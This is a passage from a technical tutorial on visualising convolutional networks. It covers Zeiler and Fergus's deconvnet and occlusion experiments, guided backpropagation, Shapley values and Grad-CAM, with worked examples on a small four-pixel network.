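Neither one undoes a convolution. Filter f turns the pair (2, 1) into 1, and the transposed filter turns that 1 into (1, −1), not back into (2, 1). *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) advises against the name because in mathematics a deconvolution is the inverse of a convolution. *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration* (2025) makes the same point and notes that little work has gone into building a layer that is a true inverse.

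### What the layers respond to

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps in layers 2 to 5 and found each one's nine strongest activations among the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They projected each activation separately and printed the nine projections next to the image patches they came from. Unlike the dataset searches that Erhan and colleagues had criticised, the projections show which part of each image excited the feature. Differences among the nine also show how much a pattern can vary and still excite the feature.

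Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had features for textures such as mesh, and for text. Layer 4 had features more specific to particular classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

One feature in layer 5 shows why the projections are useful. Its nine image patches seem to have little in common, and a person looking only at them would probably search for a similarity among the foreground objects. The projections show that the feature responds to the grass in the background.

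Zeiler and Fergus based their descriptions of the features on their own interpretation of the pictures. The nine strongest activations out of 50,000 images are also little evidence of what activates the same feature moderately, so a map that responds most to dogs' faces may respond to other things as well. Two of their measurements support the general trend without relying on the pictures. When they slightly shifted, rotated or enlarged five photographs, the first layer's features changed dramatically, while the top layer's changed much less. They also trained a simple linear classifier on the features of each layer. Its accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 76.6% with layer 4 and 86.2% with layer 5. Later layers therefore respond more steadily to an object and carry more information about its class, though neither result confirms what any particular feature detects.

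Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, found a similar progression from edges to nearly whole objects in CaffeNet, a replica of AlexNet. This is modest confirmation, because they showed only two features per layer and used a network of almost the same design.

Zeiler and Fergus also projected each feature's strongest activation back to pixels at several points during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, but the upper layers needed 40 to 50. Some features' projections changed abruptly between these points because a different training image now produced the strongest activation.

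### Diagnosing AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus visualized AlexNet's features in the hope of designing a better network. The first-layer filters, which can be viewed without a deconvnet, covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are spaced too far apart. AlexNet's first-layer filters move four pixels at a time, so a pattern that repeats more than once every eight pixels looks coarser than it is.

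They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step, or stride, from four pixels to two. The new network's second-layer projections had no visible aliasing, and it classified images more accurately. The table gives single networks' validation errors. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five highest-scoring.

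| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus reproduced it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The same, with more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

This is a rare case in which pictures of a network's features led to a measurable improvement. However, the redesigned network also differed from AlexNet in other ways. Its second layer had a stride of two, and it included all the connections in layers 3 to 5, whereas AlexNet, which was divided between two graphics cards, left some out. Zeiler and Fergus did not report the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the 2.1-point reduction in top-1 error came from fixing the faults they had seen. Adding feature maps to the middle layers, a change for which they cited no visualisation, reduced the error by another 0.9 points.

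### A gradient with one rule changed

A month after the deconvnet paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* compared the deconvnet with backpropagation layer by layer.

| Layer | Gradient | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | convolve with the flipped filter | convolve with the flipped filter |
| Max pooling | send the signal to the position of the maximum | send the signal to the position in the switch |
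| ReLU | pass the signal where the forward input was positive | pass the signal where the signal itself is positive |

The first two rows describe identical calculations. Only the ReLU differs. If x is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and r is the signal that arrives from above on the backward pass, the signal that continues downwards is

gradient: r if x > 0, otherwise 0

deconvnet: r if r > 0, otherwise 0.

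In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain that backpropagation uses the lower layers, and so the image, to determine which paths took part in the computation, while the deconvnet uses the higher layers to determine which paths had a favourable effect on the chosen unit.

The two methods also start from different values, 1 for the gradient and the activation itself for the deconvnet. For G on input A, the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 1) and the projection is three times that. Both pictures show the same edge because no negative signal reaches a ReLU in this case.

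Simonyan and colleagues considered the gradient more general than the deconvnet because it can start from any unit, including a class score in the last, fully connected layer. The deconvnet's rule can also start from a class score. Captum, a current attribution library for PyTorch, implements deconvolution as an ordinary gradient with the ReLU rule replaced, and it can start from a class score or a chosen hidden neuron.

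### Networks without pooling, and guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) asked whether convolutional networks need max pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution of stride two. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their best network of this kind had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a comparable network with pooling.

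The new design caused a problem for the deconvnet because a network without max pooling has no switches. The deconvnet's ReLU rule ignores the forward pass, so without switches the backward pass uses only the strength of the starting activation from the photograph. For a given unit, every photograph produces the same picture, only brighter or darker. Springenberg and colleagues got clear patterns this way in the first three layers, but no recognisable structure in higher layers. They explained that a higher-layer unit responds to many different patterns, so no single image can represent all of them, and the projection has to be tied to a particular photograph.

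Their solution, guided backpropagation, applies both ReLU rules at once. A signal passes back through a ReLU only if the signal and the forward input are both positive. The record of which units were active during the forward pass makes the picture depend on the photograph, as the switches did before. The table shows what each rule does with a signal of 2 or −2.

| Forward input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
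|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their trained ImageNet network, which restored the switches the deconvnet uses. Guided backpropagation still produced much sharper pictures. Because adding pooling after training might have handicapped the deconvnet, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures. Grün and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest pictures on another network, VGG-16.

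These comparisons use only a handful of photographs and judge the pictures by how they look. Sharpness is a weak criterion, since a picture can be sharp without reflecting what the network has learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, reports that guided backpropagation's maps look much the same after random values replace the network's weights, and lists this as one of the strongest objections to the method.

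The review also describes the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as ordinary backpropagation that additionally suppresses signals of the opposite sign. That is accurate for guided backpropagation but not for the deconvnet, which lets a positive signal through a unit that was inactive on the forward pass. For example, in the input C = (4, 3, 2, 0), brightness falls from each pixel to the next. Filter g gives −1 and −2, so G is 0 and the image contains no rising edge. Class 1 has a weight of 2 on G, so a signal of 1 starting at the class 1 score reaches G as a signal of 2. The deconvnet passes it on because it is positive. If G's tied switch points to the left pair, the projection is (−2, 2, 1, −1), and its strongest feature is a rising edge that is not in the image. The gradient and guided backpropagation both give (0, 0, 1, −1), which is the falling edge that filter f found on the right.

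### Evidence against a class disappears

On input A, the right-hand edge lowers the score of class 2, which is 3F − G. Because that score is 0, a projection that started from it would be blank, so the calculation again starts from a signal of 1. The weights send 3 to F and −1 to G. Unpooling puts the 3 on the left and the −1 on the right, and rectification sets the −1 to zero. Only F's pattern remains:

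| Method | Result for class 2 on input A |
|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
| Deconvnet | (3, −3, 0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, −3, 0, 0) |

The edge on the right cancels the whole contribution of the edge on the left, yet the projection leaves it black, as if it had no effect. The picture therefore doesn't show why class 2 scored only 0. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists this inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback of both methods. Springenberg and colleagues deliberately blocked signals from neurons that reduce the activation they were visualising, and the cleaner pictures are partly a result of that.

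The rule can also delete supporting evidence. A network can raise a score by switching off a unit that would have lowered it, and the signal along that path is negative when it reaches the ReLU, although the overall effect is positive. The unit 1 − max(1 − x, 0), used earlier to illustrate saturation, works this way. At x = 0.5 it is not saturated and its gradient is 1. But the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1 at every value of x, and the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both set it to zero, so they never give x any credit.

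*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that both methods violate the sensitivity condition of Sundararajan and colleagues, as the plain gradient does. In this example they violate it more often than the gradient, which fails only where the unit is saturated. Springenberg and colleagues also pointed out that neither method computes a true gradient. The values in their pictures are therefore not rates of change and cannot be used to predict how the output would respond to a brighter pixel.

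### What a projection adds to a saliency map

A projection shows the shape of the pattern a feature matched, which a saliency map does not. On input A, the saliency map for class 1 is (1, 1, 2, 2), while the projection of G is (0, 0, −3, 3). The projection shows that the match on the right was a rising edge, and it leaves out the edge on the left, which excited a different feature. The layer-5 grass feature shows the same advantage on a larger scale. A saliency map for one of those photographs would have shown which pixels the class score was sensitive to, and could have been dark over the grass even though a feature was responding to it.

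Most of this advantage comes from the choice of starting point and from keeping the signs. The gradient of G, displayed with its signs, shows the same edge as the projection. The deconvnet's change to the ReLU rule makes the picture cleaner by removing negative signals, but this also loses information. A plain gradient started from a hidden feature can therefore show what that feature matched, though the picture will be noisier.

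The projection shows what excited a feature. Zeiler and Fergus checked this in a few photographs by covering the region shown, and the feature's activation fell. The projection does not show whether the feature affected the final decision. In the four-pixel network, the projection of G is (0, 0, −3, 3) for both class 1, which G supports, and class 2, which it opposes.

### Networks without ReLU or max pooling

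Many current image networks, including most vision transformers, have no max pooling and replace the ReLU with a smoother function, commonly GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both can output slightly negative values. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) gives the minimum output as about −0.17 for GELU and about −0.28 for SiLU.

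Zeiler and Fergus set negative signals to zero because the feature maps they were reconstructing could not be negative. That reason does not apply to a network with GELU units, whose feature maps can be negative. Without max pooling, the network also has no switches, so the original method could not link its reconstruction to a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation needs no switches, but it relies on each unit being either on or off, and a GELU unit has no sharp boundary between the two.

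Captum's deconvolution replaces the backward rule only in ReLU modules. According to its documentation, the replacement fails if the model calls ReLU as a plain function instead. A network built with GELU instead of ReLU has no modules to replace, so Captum would return the ordinary gradient labelled as a deconvolution.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) proposes backward rules that also suit these functions. Instead of passing or blocking a signal v, it multiplies v by a soft gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the forward input z. For ReLU and GELU the rule is

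v × Φ(z/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets how gradual the gate is. For SiLU, the logistic function takes the place of Φ. With τ = 1, a unit whose forward input was −1 passes about 16% of the signal, where the ordinary ReLU gradient would pass none. The gate ignores the sign of the signal, so negative evidence gets through. In this respect the newer rule is closer to the gradient of Simonyan and colleagues than to the deconvnet.

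## Occlusion tests: hiding part of the image and running the network again (2013)

The occlusion test measures how much a region of a photograph affects the network's answer, which a deconvnet projection cannot show. For a network output f, an image x and a patch P, the occlusion score is

score(P) = f(x) − f(x with P replaced).

A positive score means that hiding the patch lowered the output, so the patch supported that output, and a negative score means that hiding it raised the output.

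### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus used the test to find out whether their network located the object in a photograph or inferred the label from the surroundings. A network might label a picture "boat" because it contains a lot of water. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, producing a map of where covering the image lowered that probability most. They also recorded the most probable label at each position.

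The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the object. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network responds to local structure and doesn't rely only on the broad scene. In the course notes *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) calls these results very surprising, because it had been far from clear that a "dog" classifier might depend on one small part of a picture. The published evidence is three photographs, of a Pomeranian, a car and an Afghan hound.

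The test needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose weights are secret. The user must choose the size of the patch, the distance it moves each time and what fills it. Grün and colleagues found that even the colour of the patch affects which regions appear important.

### Hiding pairs in the four-pixel network

In the four-pixel network, the natural patches are the left and right pairs. The table shows the effect of replacing each pair in input A = (2, 1, 0, 3) with zeros, one pair at a time.

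| Hidden | Class 1 score | Occlusion score, class 1 | Class 2 score | Occlusion score, class 2 | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | | 0 | | 99.91% |
| Left pair | 6 | 1 | −3 | 3 | 99.99% |
| Right pair | 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 11.9% |

For class 1, the right pair matters six times as much as the left, but its pixels are only twice as bright in the saliency map. For class 2, the scores of 3 and −3 show that the right-hand edge cancels the left-hand one. The saliency map did not show whether the evidence from the right-hand edge was positive or negative, and the deconvnet left that edge black.

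The appendix of *Grad-CAM* (2016) includes occlusion maps for a photograph of a cat and a dog. The paper treats regions that lowered the "tiger cat" score when hidden as evidence for that class, and says that regions that raised the score might indicate the presence of other, confusing classes.

As with gradients, the sign of the change can depend on whether the user records scores or probabilities. Hiding the left pair lowers the score of class 1 but slightly raises its probability. Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, while *Grad-CAM* recorded class scores, so the same region can have a negative value in one kind of map and a positive value in the other.

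### The link to derivatives

Occlusion and saliency are more closely related than they look. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, considered the simplest case, in which zero replaces a single input feature xᵢ. The change in the class score S is then

S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × (average of ∂S/∂xᵢ as xᵢ goes from 0 to its actual value).

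The first pixel of A has the value 2. As it rises from 0 to 2, the score of class 1 stays flat until the pixel passes its neighbour's value of 1, then rises at a rate of 1. The average rate is 0.5, and multiplying it by the pixel's value of 2 gives an occlusion score of 1. Gradient times input uses only the rate at the end of this path and gives 2.

Because of this averaging, occlusion can detect a feature whose effect has levelled off, as in the saturated unit described earlier. Integrated gradients also averages derivatives along a path, but it changes all the pixels together, whereas occlusion changes one pixel and leaves the others at their actual values.

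Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local method because it describes how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input. They call occlusion global because it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline.

### The cost of a map

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction. The occlusion map therefore takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. A saliency map takes one forward and one backward pass, whatever the size of the image.

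The patch's stride has the largest effect on the number of passes. With a stride of 1, the same patch would need 193 × 193 = 37,249 passes. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) rejected such dense sliding as "prohibitively slow". It used a 29-pixel patch and a stride of 3, which still takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 passes, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image.

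A large stride makes the map coarse and can make it look jagged. For a related method that also hides patches, *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) found that strides of 1 to 5 pixels gave almost the same result, and used 5. If this holds for plain occlusion, most of the computation at a stride of 1 is unnecessary.

### The size of the patch

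A large patch can cover several features, so the map can't show which of them mattered. A small patch may remove too little to change the output, or may change it for reasons mostly unrelated to the object.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed both effects in *SAM*. They placed a tennis ball on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and tried patches from 5 to 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because enough of the ball always stayed visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked region grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. A 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball from positions that span 71 pixels, so the map blurs the ball across that width. The right patch size therefore depends on the object's size, which the user of an automated test may not know.

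Bansal and colleagues then compared occlusion maps made with a 29-pixel patch to maps made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks. On average, occlusion maps changed more with the patch size than SmoothGrad maps did with the number of noisy copies. Two of the networks had been trained to ignore small changes to pixels, which made their gradient-based maps more stable but did not significantly help their occlusion maps. The researchers suggested that such networks resist changes to individual pixels but not to whole patches.

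Changing the patch size by even one pixel can matter if a program uses the map for a further task. Changing it from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 left the maps almost identical, but their accuracy in locating the object varied by about 10% of its average.

At the smallest size, a patch of one pixel, the signs become hard to interpret. For class 1 on input A, hiding the pixels one at a time gives

| Patch size | Occlusion scores, left to right |
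|---|---|
| One pixel | 1, −1, 0, 6 |
| Two pixels | 1, 6 |
| Four pixels | 7 |

As with the gradient, the second pixel's score is negative only because darkening it strengthens the left-hand edge. The scores of the two left pixels add up to 0, but hiding both lowers the network's output by 1, so adding up the map for a small patch doesn't give the map for a large one.

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports the same difficulties with a photograph of an elephant. Its method averages over possible contents for the hidden pixels instead of painting them grey. The researchers were surprised that removing a single pixel affected the prediction, but they found the signs of these effects hard to interpret. They also compared the top 5% of pixels by this measure with the top 5% by gradient, and found that the gradient's pixels lay mainly on the object itself, while single-pixel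 removal picked out its outline.

*Grad-CAM* compared patches of 10 to 90 pixels and judged 35 by 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That judgement is about how the map looks, so it doesn't show which size best reflects the network. In a comparison by Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrated on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were large. It is safer to try several sizes than to trust one, and to be suspicious of any region that stands out at only one size.

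### Evidence that occurs twice

Like a saliency map, a test that hides one region at a time misses evidence that appears twice in the image. For example, the input D = (3, 1, 3, 0) has a falling edge in each half. Filter f responds with 2 on the left and 3 on the right, max pooling keeps the 3, and class 1 scores 3.

Hiding the left pair doesn't change the score, because max pooling was already discarding its value. Hiding the right pair lowers the score by only 1, because max pooling then uses the value from the left-hand edge. Hiding both lowers it by 3. Someone who hid only one pair at a time would conclude that the left pair is irrelevant and the right pair nearly irrelevant, although the whole score comes from these two edges.

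This weakens the evidence about scenery in Zeiler and Fergus's experiment. The drop in probability when the square covers the object shows that the network relies on the object, but a flat map over the background is much weaker evidence that the network ignores the scenery. If a network uses grass as evidence and grass fills half the picture, a small square leaves most of the grass visible, and the probability may hardly change. The test therefore detects compact evidence more easily than evidence spread across the scene. Covering the whole background at once would be a better check, but Zeiler and Fergus did not report doing this.

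The opposite error occurs when two regions matter only in combination. If a feature responds only when both eyes of a face are visible, hiding either eye removes the whole response. Each eye's score then equals the whole response, so the two scores add up to twice that response.

The Shapley value handles both cases. In cooperative game theory, it is used to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are regions of the image and the payoff is the class score. All the regions start hidden and are revealed one by one. Each region's credit is the rise in the score when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order.

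For D, the two pairs can appear in either order. If the left pair appears first, it adds 2 and the right pair then adds 1. If the right pair appears first, it adds 3 and the left pair then adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for the left pair and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for the right.

| Measure for class 1 on input D | Left pair | Right pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: hide one region, leave the rest visible | 0 | 1 | 1 |
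| Inclusion: reveal one region, leave the rest hidden | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the score of 3. They always add up to the difference between the scores for the full image and the fully hidden one.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) treats these three measures as different ways to summarise the same kind of experiment. A longer paper, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise the results. It connects them all to cooperative game theory and argues for the Shapley value over other ways of dividing credit among features.

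Occlusion measures only one of the cases that the Shapley value averages over, the one where everything else is visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it a "single-coalition" estimate of the Shapley value, where a coalition is a set of visible regions. According to the survey, the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside.

Statistical independence alone does not make the occlusion scores equal the Shapley values. Even if the left and right pairs of the four-pixel network were drawn independently at random, the occlusion scores for D would still be 0 and 1, while the Shapley values would be 1 and 2. The two measures agree when the network adds up the regions' contributions without any interaction, as it does for A, where both measures give 1 and 6 for class 1.

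The Shapley value is difficult to use because it takes so much computation. Dividing a 224-pixel image into squares of 32 pixels gives 49 regions, which can be visible or hidden in 2⁴⁹ combinations, about 560 trillion. Practical methods test a sample of these combinations and estimate the rest. Bau considers Shapley values best suited to models with only a few variables. For photographs, a precaution that takes less computation is to hide pairs of regions together when hiding them one at a time has surprisingly little effect.

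### The same part of five dogs' faces

An occlusion map describes only one photograph, a limitation that Bau also lists. In another experiment, Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to compare photographs. Older recognition systems often had an explicit mechanism for matching parts across images, such as the eyes of different faces. Convolutional networks have no such mechanism, so Zeiler and Fergus tested whether theirs had learned to match parts anyway.

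They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, for example the left eye. For image i and layer l, they computed how the features changed,

εᵢ = (features of the original image) − (features of the covered image),

and kept only the sign of each entry. They then compared every pair of images by the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two lists differ. A low value means that covering the part changed the features in the same directions in different dogs. For comparison, they also covered random parts of the dogs.

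| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, covering an eye had more consistent effects than covering a random region. Zeiler and Fergus took this as evidence that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence" between parts. In layer 7, the differences almost disappeared. They suggested that the upper layers might be distinguishing between breeds.

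Five photographs give only ten pairs, and each photograph appears in four of them, so the comparisons are not independent. In layer 5, the result for the eyes is fairly clear because their ranges do not overlap with the range for the random regions, although the range for the nose does. In layer 7, the largest difference, 0.005, is well within the stated ranges.

A simpler explanation is also possible for the layer-5 result. Each of layer 5's 256 feature maps is a 6 by 6 grid that preserves the spatial layout of the image. If the dogs' eyes were in similar places in the five photographs, covering them would alter the same grid positions each time, whatever the network had learned about eyes, while covering random regions would alter different positions. Layer 7 is fully connected and has no grid, so the difference would shrink there under this explanation too. Covering the same location in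 all five photographs, regardless of what it contained, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The experiment shows that hiding an eye had similar effects across these five dogs, but not that the network recognizes eyes as the same part in different dogs.

### Occlusion in 2026

Researchers still use sliding patches, with variations. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a 5-by-5-pixel window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that contain it, which reduces the dependence on any single window position. The paper uses these maps to compare networks of different depths, and finds that at equal accuracy, the shallower networks tended to spread their evidence slightly more widely over the image.

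In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review more than 100 studies of networks that analyse tissue images. They class gradient maps, Grad-CAM and most other attribution methods as correlational. A region may score highly in such a map because it accompanies the feature that drives the prediction. They recommend occlusion or similar tests for checking whether a region actually influences the output, because these tests change the image and measure the result.

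The review limits this claim in two ways. First, the evidence holds only for the way the region was hidden, and a flat colour does not look like tissue. Second, the test shows only what affects the model's prediction. A network may depend on a region that means nothing to a pathologist, so the review treats influencing the prediction and making medical sense as separate requirements.

The amount of computation is a greater obstacle in pathology than with ordinary photographs. A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, and at a stride of 8, every billion pixels would require about 16 million patch positions. Innani and colleagues therefore consider occlusion feasible only for selected parts of a slide. They describe it as a way to check other explanations, note that it has not been clinically validated, and advise testing several patch sizes. They also recommend publishing at least one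 gradient-based map and one made by hiding regions of the same image, and describing where the two disagree.

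## Reading the three together (2013–2019)

Zeiler and Fergus used both the occlusion test and the deconvnet on their photographs of a Pomeranian, a car and an Afghan hound, so they could check each method against the other.

For each photograph, Zeiler and Fergus picked the layer-5 feature map with the strongest response and projected it back to pixels. They also moved a grey square across the photograph and, with one forward pass per position, recorded both the total activity in that feature map and the classifier's output.

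### The Pomeranian, the car and the Afghan hound

| Photograph | Strongest layer-5 feature | Where covering the image most affects the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a tennis ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound with people | The people's faces | The dog |

The network still labelled the first photograph "Pomeranian" for most positions of the occluding square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". The network had therefore also detected evidence for the ball, but the dog's face had outweighed it. A map of the Pomeranian's probability alone would show where that probability fell, but not which class replaced it.

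Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities rather than class scores, so it is unclear whether the score for "tennis ball" rose or stayed the same while the other score fell.

### Checking a projection with the grey square

Activity in the feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the part of the image that appeared in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection shows the structure that excites the feature, and they took this as support for their other projections.

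The check is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. A projection comes from a backward pass with an altered ReLU rule, whereas occlusion needs only ordinary forward passes, so a fault in the backward rule cannot affect the occlusion result. For input C = (4, 3, 2, 0), the deconvnet drew a rising edge on the left that was not in the image. Hiding the left pair reveals the mistake, because G stays at 0 and the score for class 1 stays at 2.

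However, the square tests only the location of a pattern. On input A, hiding the right pair lowers G from 3 to 0, which fits the projection of a rising edge there. A faulty projection that showed a falling edge in the same place would also pass. Swapping the two pixels of the right pair tests the shape better, because it keeps the brightness and reverses the edge. G again falls to 0, as expected if the feature responds only to rising edges. In a photograph, the equivalent is to alter the suspected pattern while keeping the region's overall brightness and colour.

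The published check also covers only the strongest feature in each of three photographs. It gives reasonable support for projections of strong, compact features, but weaker support for those of the hundreds of other features.

### Strong features and decisive regions

In the car photograph, the network responded most strongly to the text, but the label depended more on the wheel. Covering the text with the square lowered the label's probability only slightly. The square probably hid enough of the text, because the text feature lost much of its activity.

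Zeiler and Fergus gave the reason in their comment on the Afghan hound: the classifier uses many feature maps, not just the strongest. A feature's effect on a class depends on both its activation and the weight that later layers give it. On input A, G is three times as strong as F, but class 2 gives F a weight of 3 and G a weight of −1. F and G therefore change the class 2 score by the same amount, but F raises it and G lowers it. Lettering also appears on shop fronts and book covers, which may be why it was weak evidence for a car, though nobody tested this. The network may also have been able to manage without the lettering as long as the rest of the car was visible.

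This gap is a fact about the network that neither method shows alone. Someone who saw only the projection might conclude that the network recognised the car by its text. The occlusion map alone would not show that the network has a strong text feature, which might determine the label of another photograph.

### A procedure that adds the gradient

Zeiler and Fergus did not use gradient saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues published a month later. Researchers began combining all three methods only after that. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the deconvnet and occlusion as complementary to gradient saliency, since the deconvnet examines activity inside the network and occlusion tests the effect of removing parts of the image.

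In *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation*, Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells (2022) classify methods by whether they visualise the input, hidden layers or output. They treat hidden-layer and output visualisations as separate categories even where the calculation is the same, because the pictures have different uses. The distinction matters for a deconvnet, which can start from either a hidden feature or a class score.

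The methods fit together in four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for a class and list the regions that are not dark, including the faint ones.
2. Cover each region in turn and record the class score, to find out whether the region counted for or against the class.
3. Find the hidden features that were active in the region and lost activity when the square covered it. Project each one back to pixels, keeping the signs.
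4. Cover only the pattern in the projection, and record both the feature's activity and the class score.

Using the saliency map to choose which regions to occlude saves computation, because testing ten regions takes ten forward passes instead of the hundreds needed for a sliding square. But the map can be dark over something important, and the occlusion tests would then skip it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example in Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Their networks learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. They compared gradient maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. As training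 progressed, LRP assigned more of the output to the tunnel, but the gradient maps did not highlight it in any of the six training runs.

The gradient maps were also brightest around the ball rather than on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained that a high gradient beside the ball marks where the ball would have to move to change the network's prediction most. The bright region in a saliency map can therefore lie next to the relevant object, so covering only the brightest pixels might miss the object.

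One safeguard is to test a coarse grid as well. A grid of 32-pixel squares adds only 49 passes.

### The procedure on the four-pixel network

The score of class 2 on input A is 0. The table combines the earlier calculations with the activity of each feature to help explain why.

| | Left pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map for class 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Occlusion score for class 2 | 3 | −3 |
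| Feature that loses activity when the pair is hidden | F, from 1 to 0 | G, from 3 to 0 |
| Projection of that feature | (1, −1), a falling edge | (−3, 3), a rising edge |
| Projection from the class 2 score, starting from a signal of 1 | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |

The right pair is faint in the saliency map, so someone who tested only the brightest region would miss it. Occlusion shows that the right pair cancels the left pair's contribution, and the projection of G shows that the pattern responsible is a rising edge. The right pair is blank in the projection from the class score.

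In a network this small, the last step covers the same two pixels as the second, so reversing the right-hand edge is a more informative check. The input becomes (2, 1, 3, 0), and the score of class 2 rises from 0 to 9. Removing the rising edge accounts for 3 of those points, and the new falling edge, which raises F from 1 to 3, accounts for the other 6. If the network had responded only to the brightness of the right pair, swapping the two pixels would not have changed the score.

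In a large network, covering one region changes many features at once, and the most active feature may not be the one that matters most to the class, as the text on the car shows. Step 3 therefore requires a way to rank the features by their effect on a chosen class.

### Grad-CAM

The gradient offers such a ranking if it stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues used it in this way in *Grad-CAM*. For class c with score y^c, and a feature map A^k with Z positions, the weight of the map is its average gradient,

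α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A_ij^k.

The method then adds up the feature maps using these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k).

The researchers chose the last convolutional layer because its features respond to parts of objects and still preserve their positions. In VGG-16 and their version of AlexNet, the map measures 14 by 14, so they enlarged it to the size of the photograph. Computing the map takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

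In the four-pixel network, the layer before pooling has two feature maps with two positions each. For class 1 on input A, the gradient for filter f is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so its weight is the average, 0.5. The gradient for filter g is 0 on the left and 2 on the right, so its weight is 1. The corresponding weights for class 2 are 1.5 for f and −0.5 for g.

| | Left pair | Right pair |
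|---|---|---|
| f after ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| g after ReLU | 0 | 3 |
| Class 1: 0.5f + g | 0.5 | 3 |
| Class 2: 1.5f − 0.5g | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Grad-CAM map for class 2, after the final ReLU | 1.5 | 0 |

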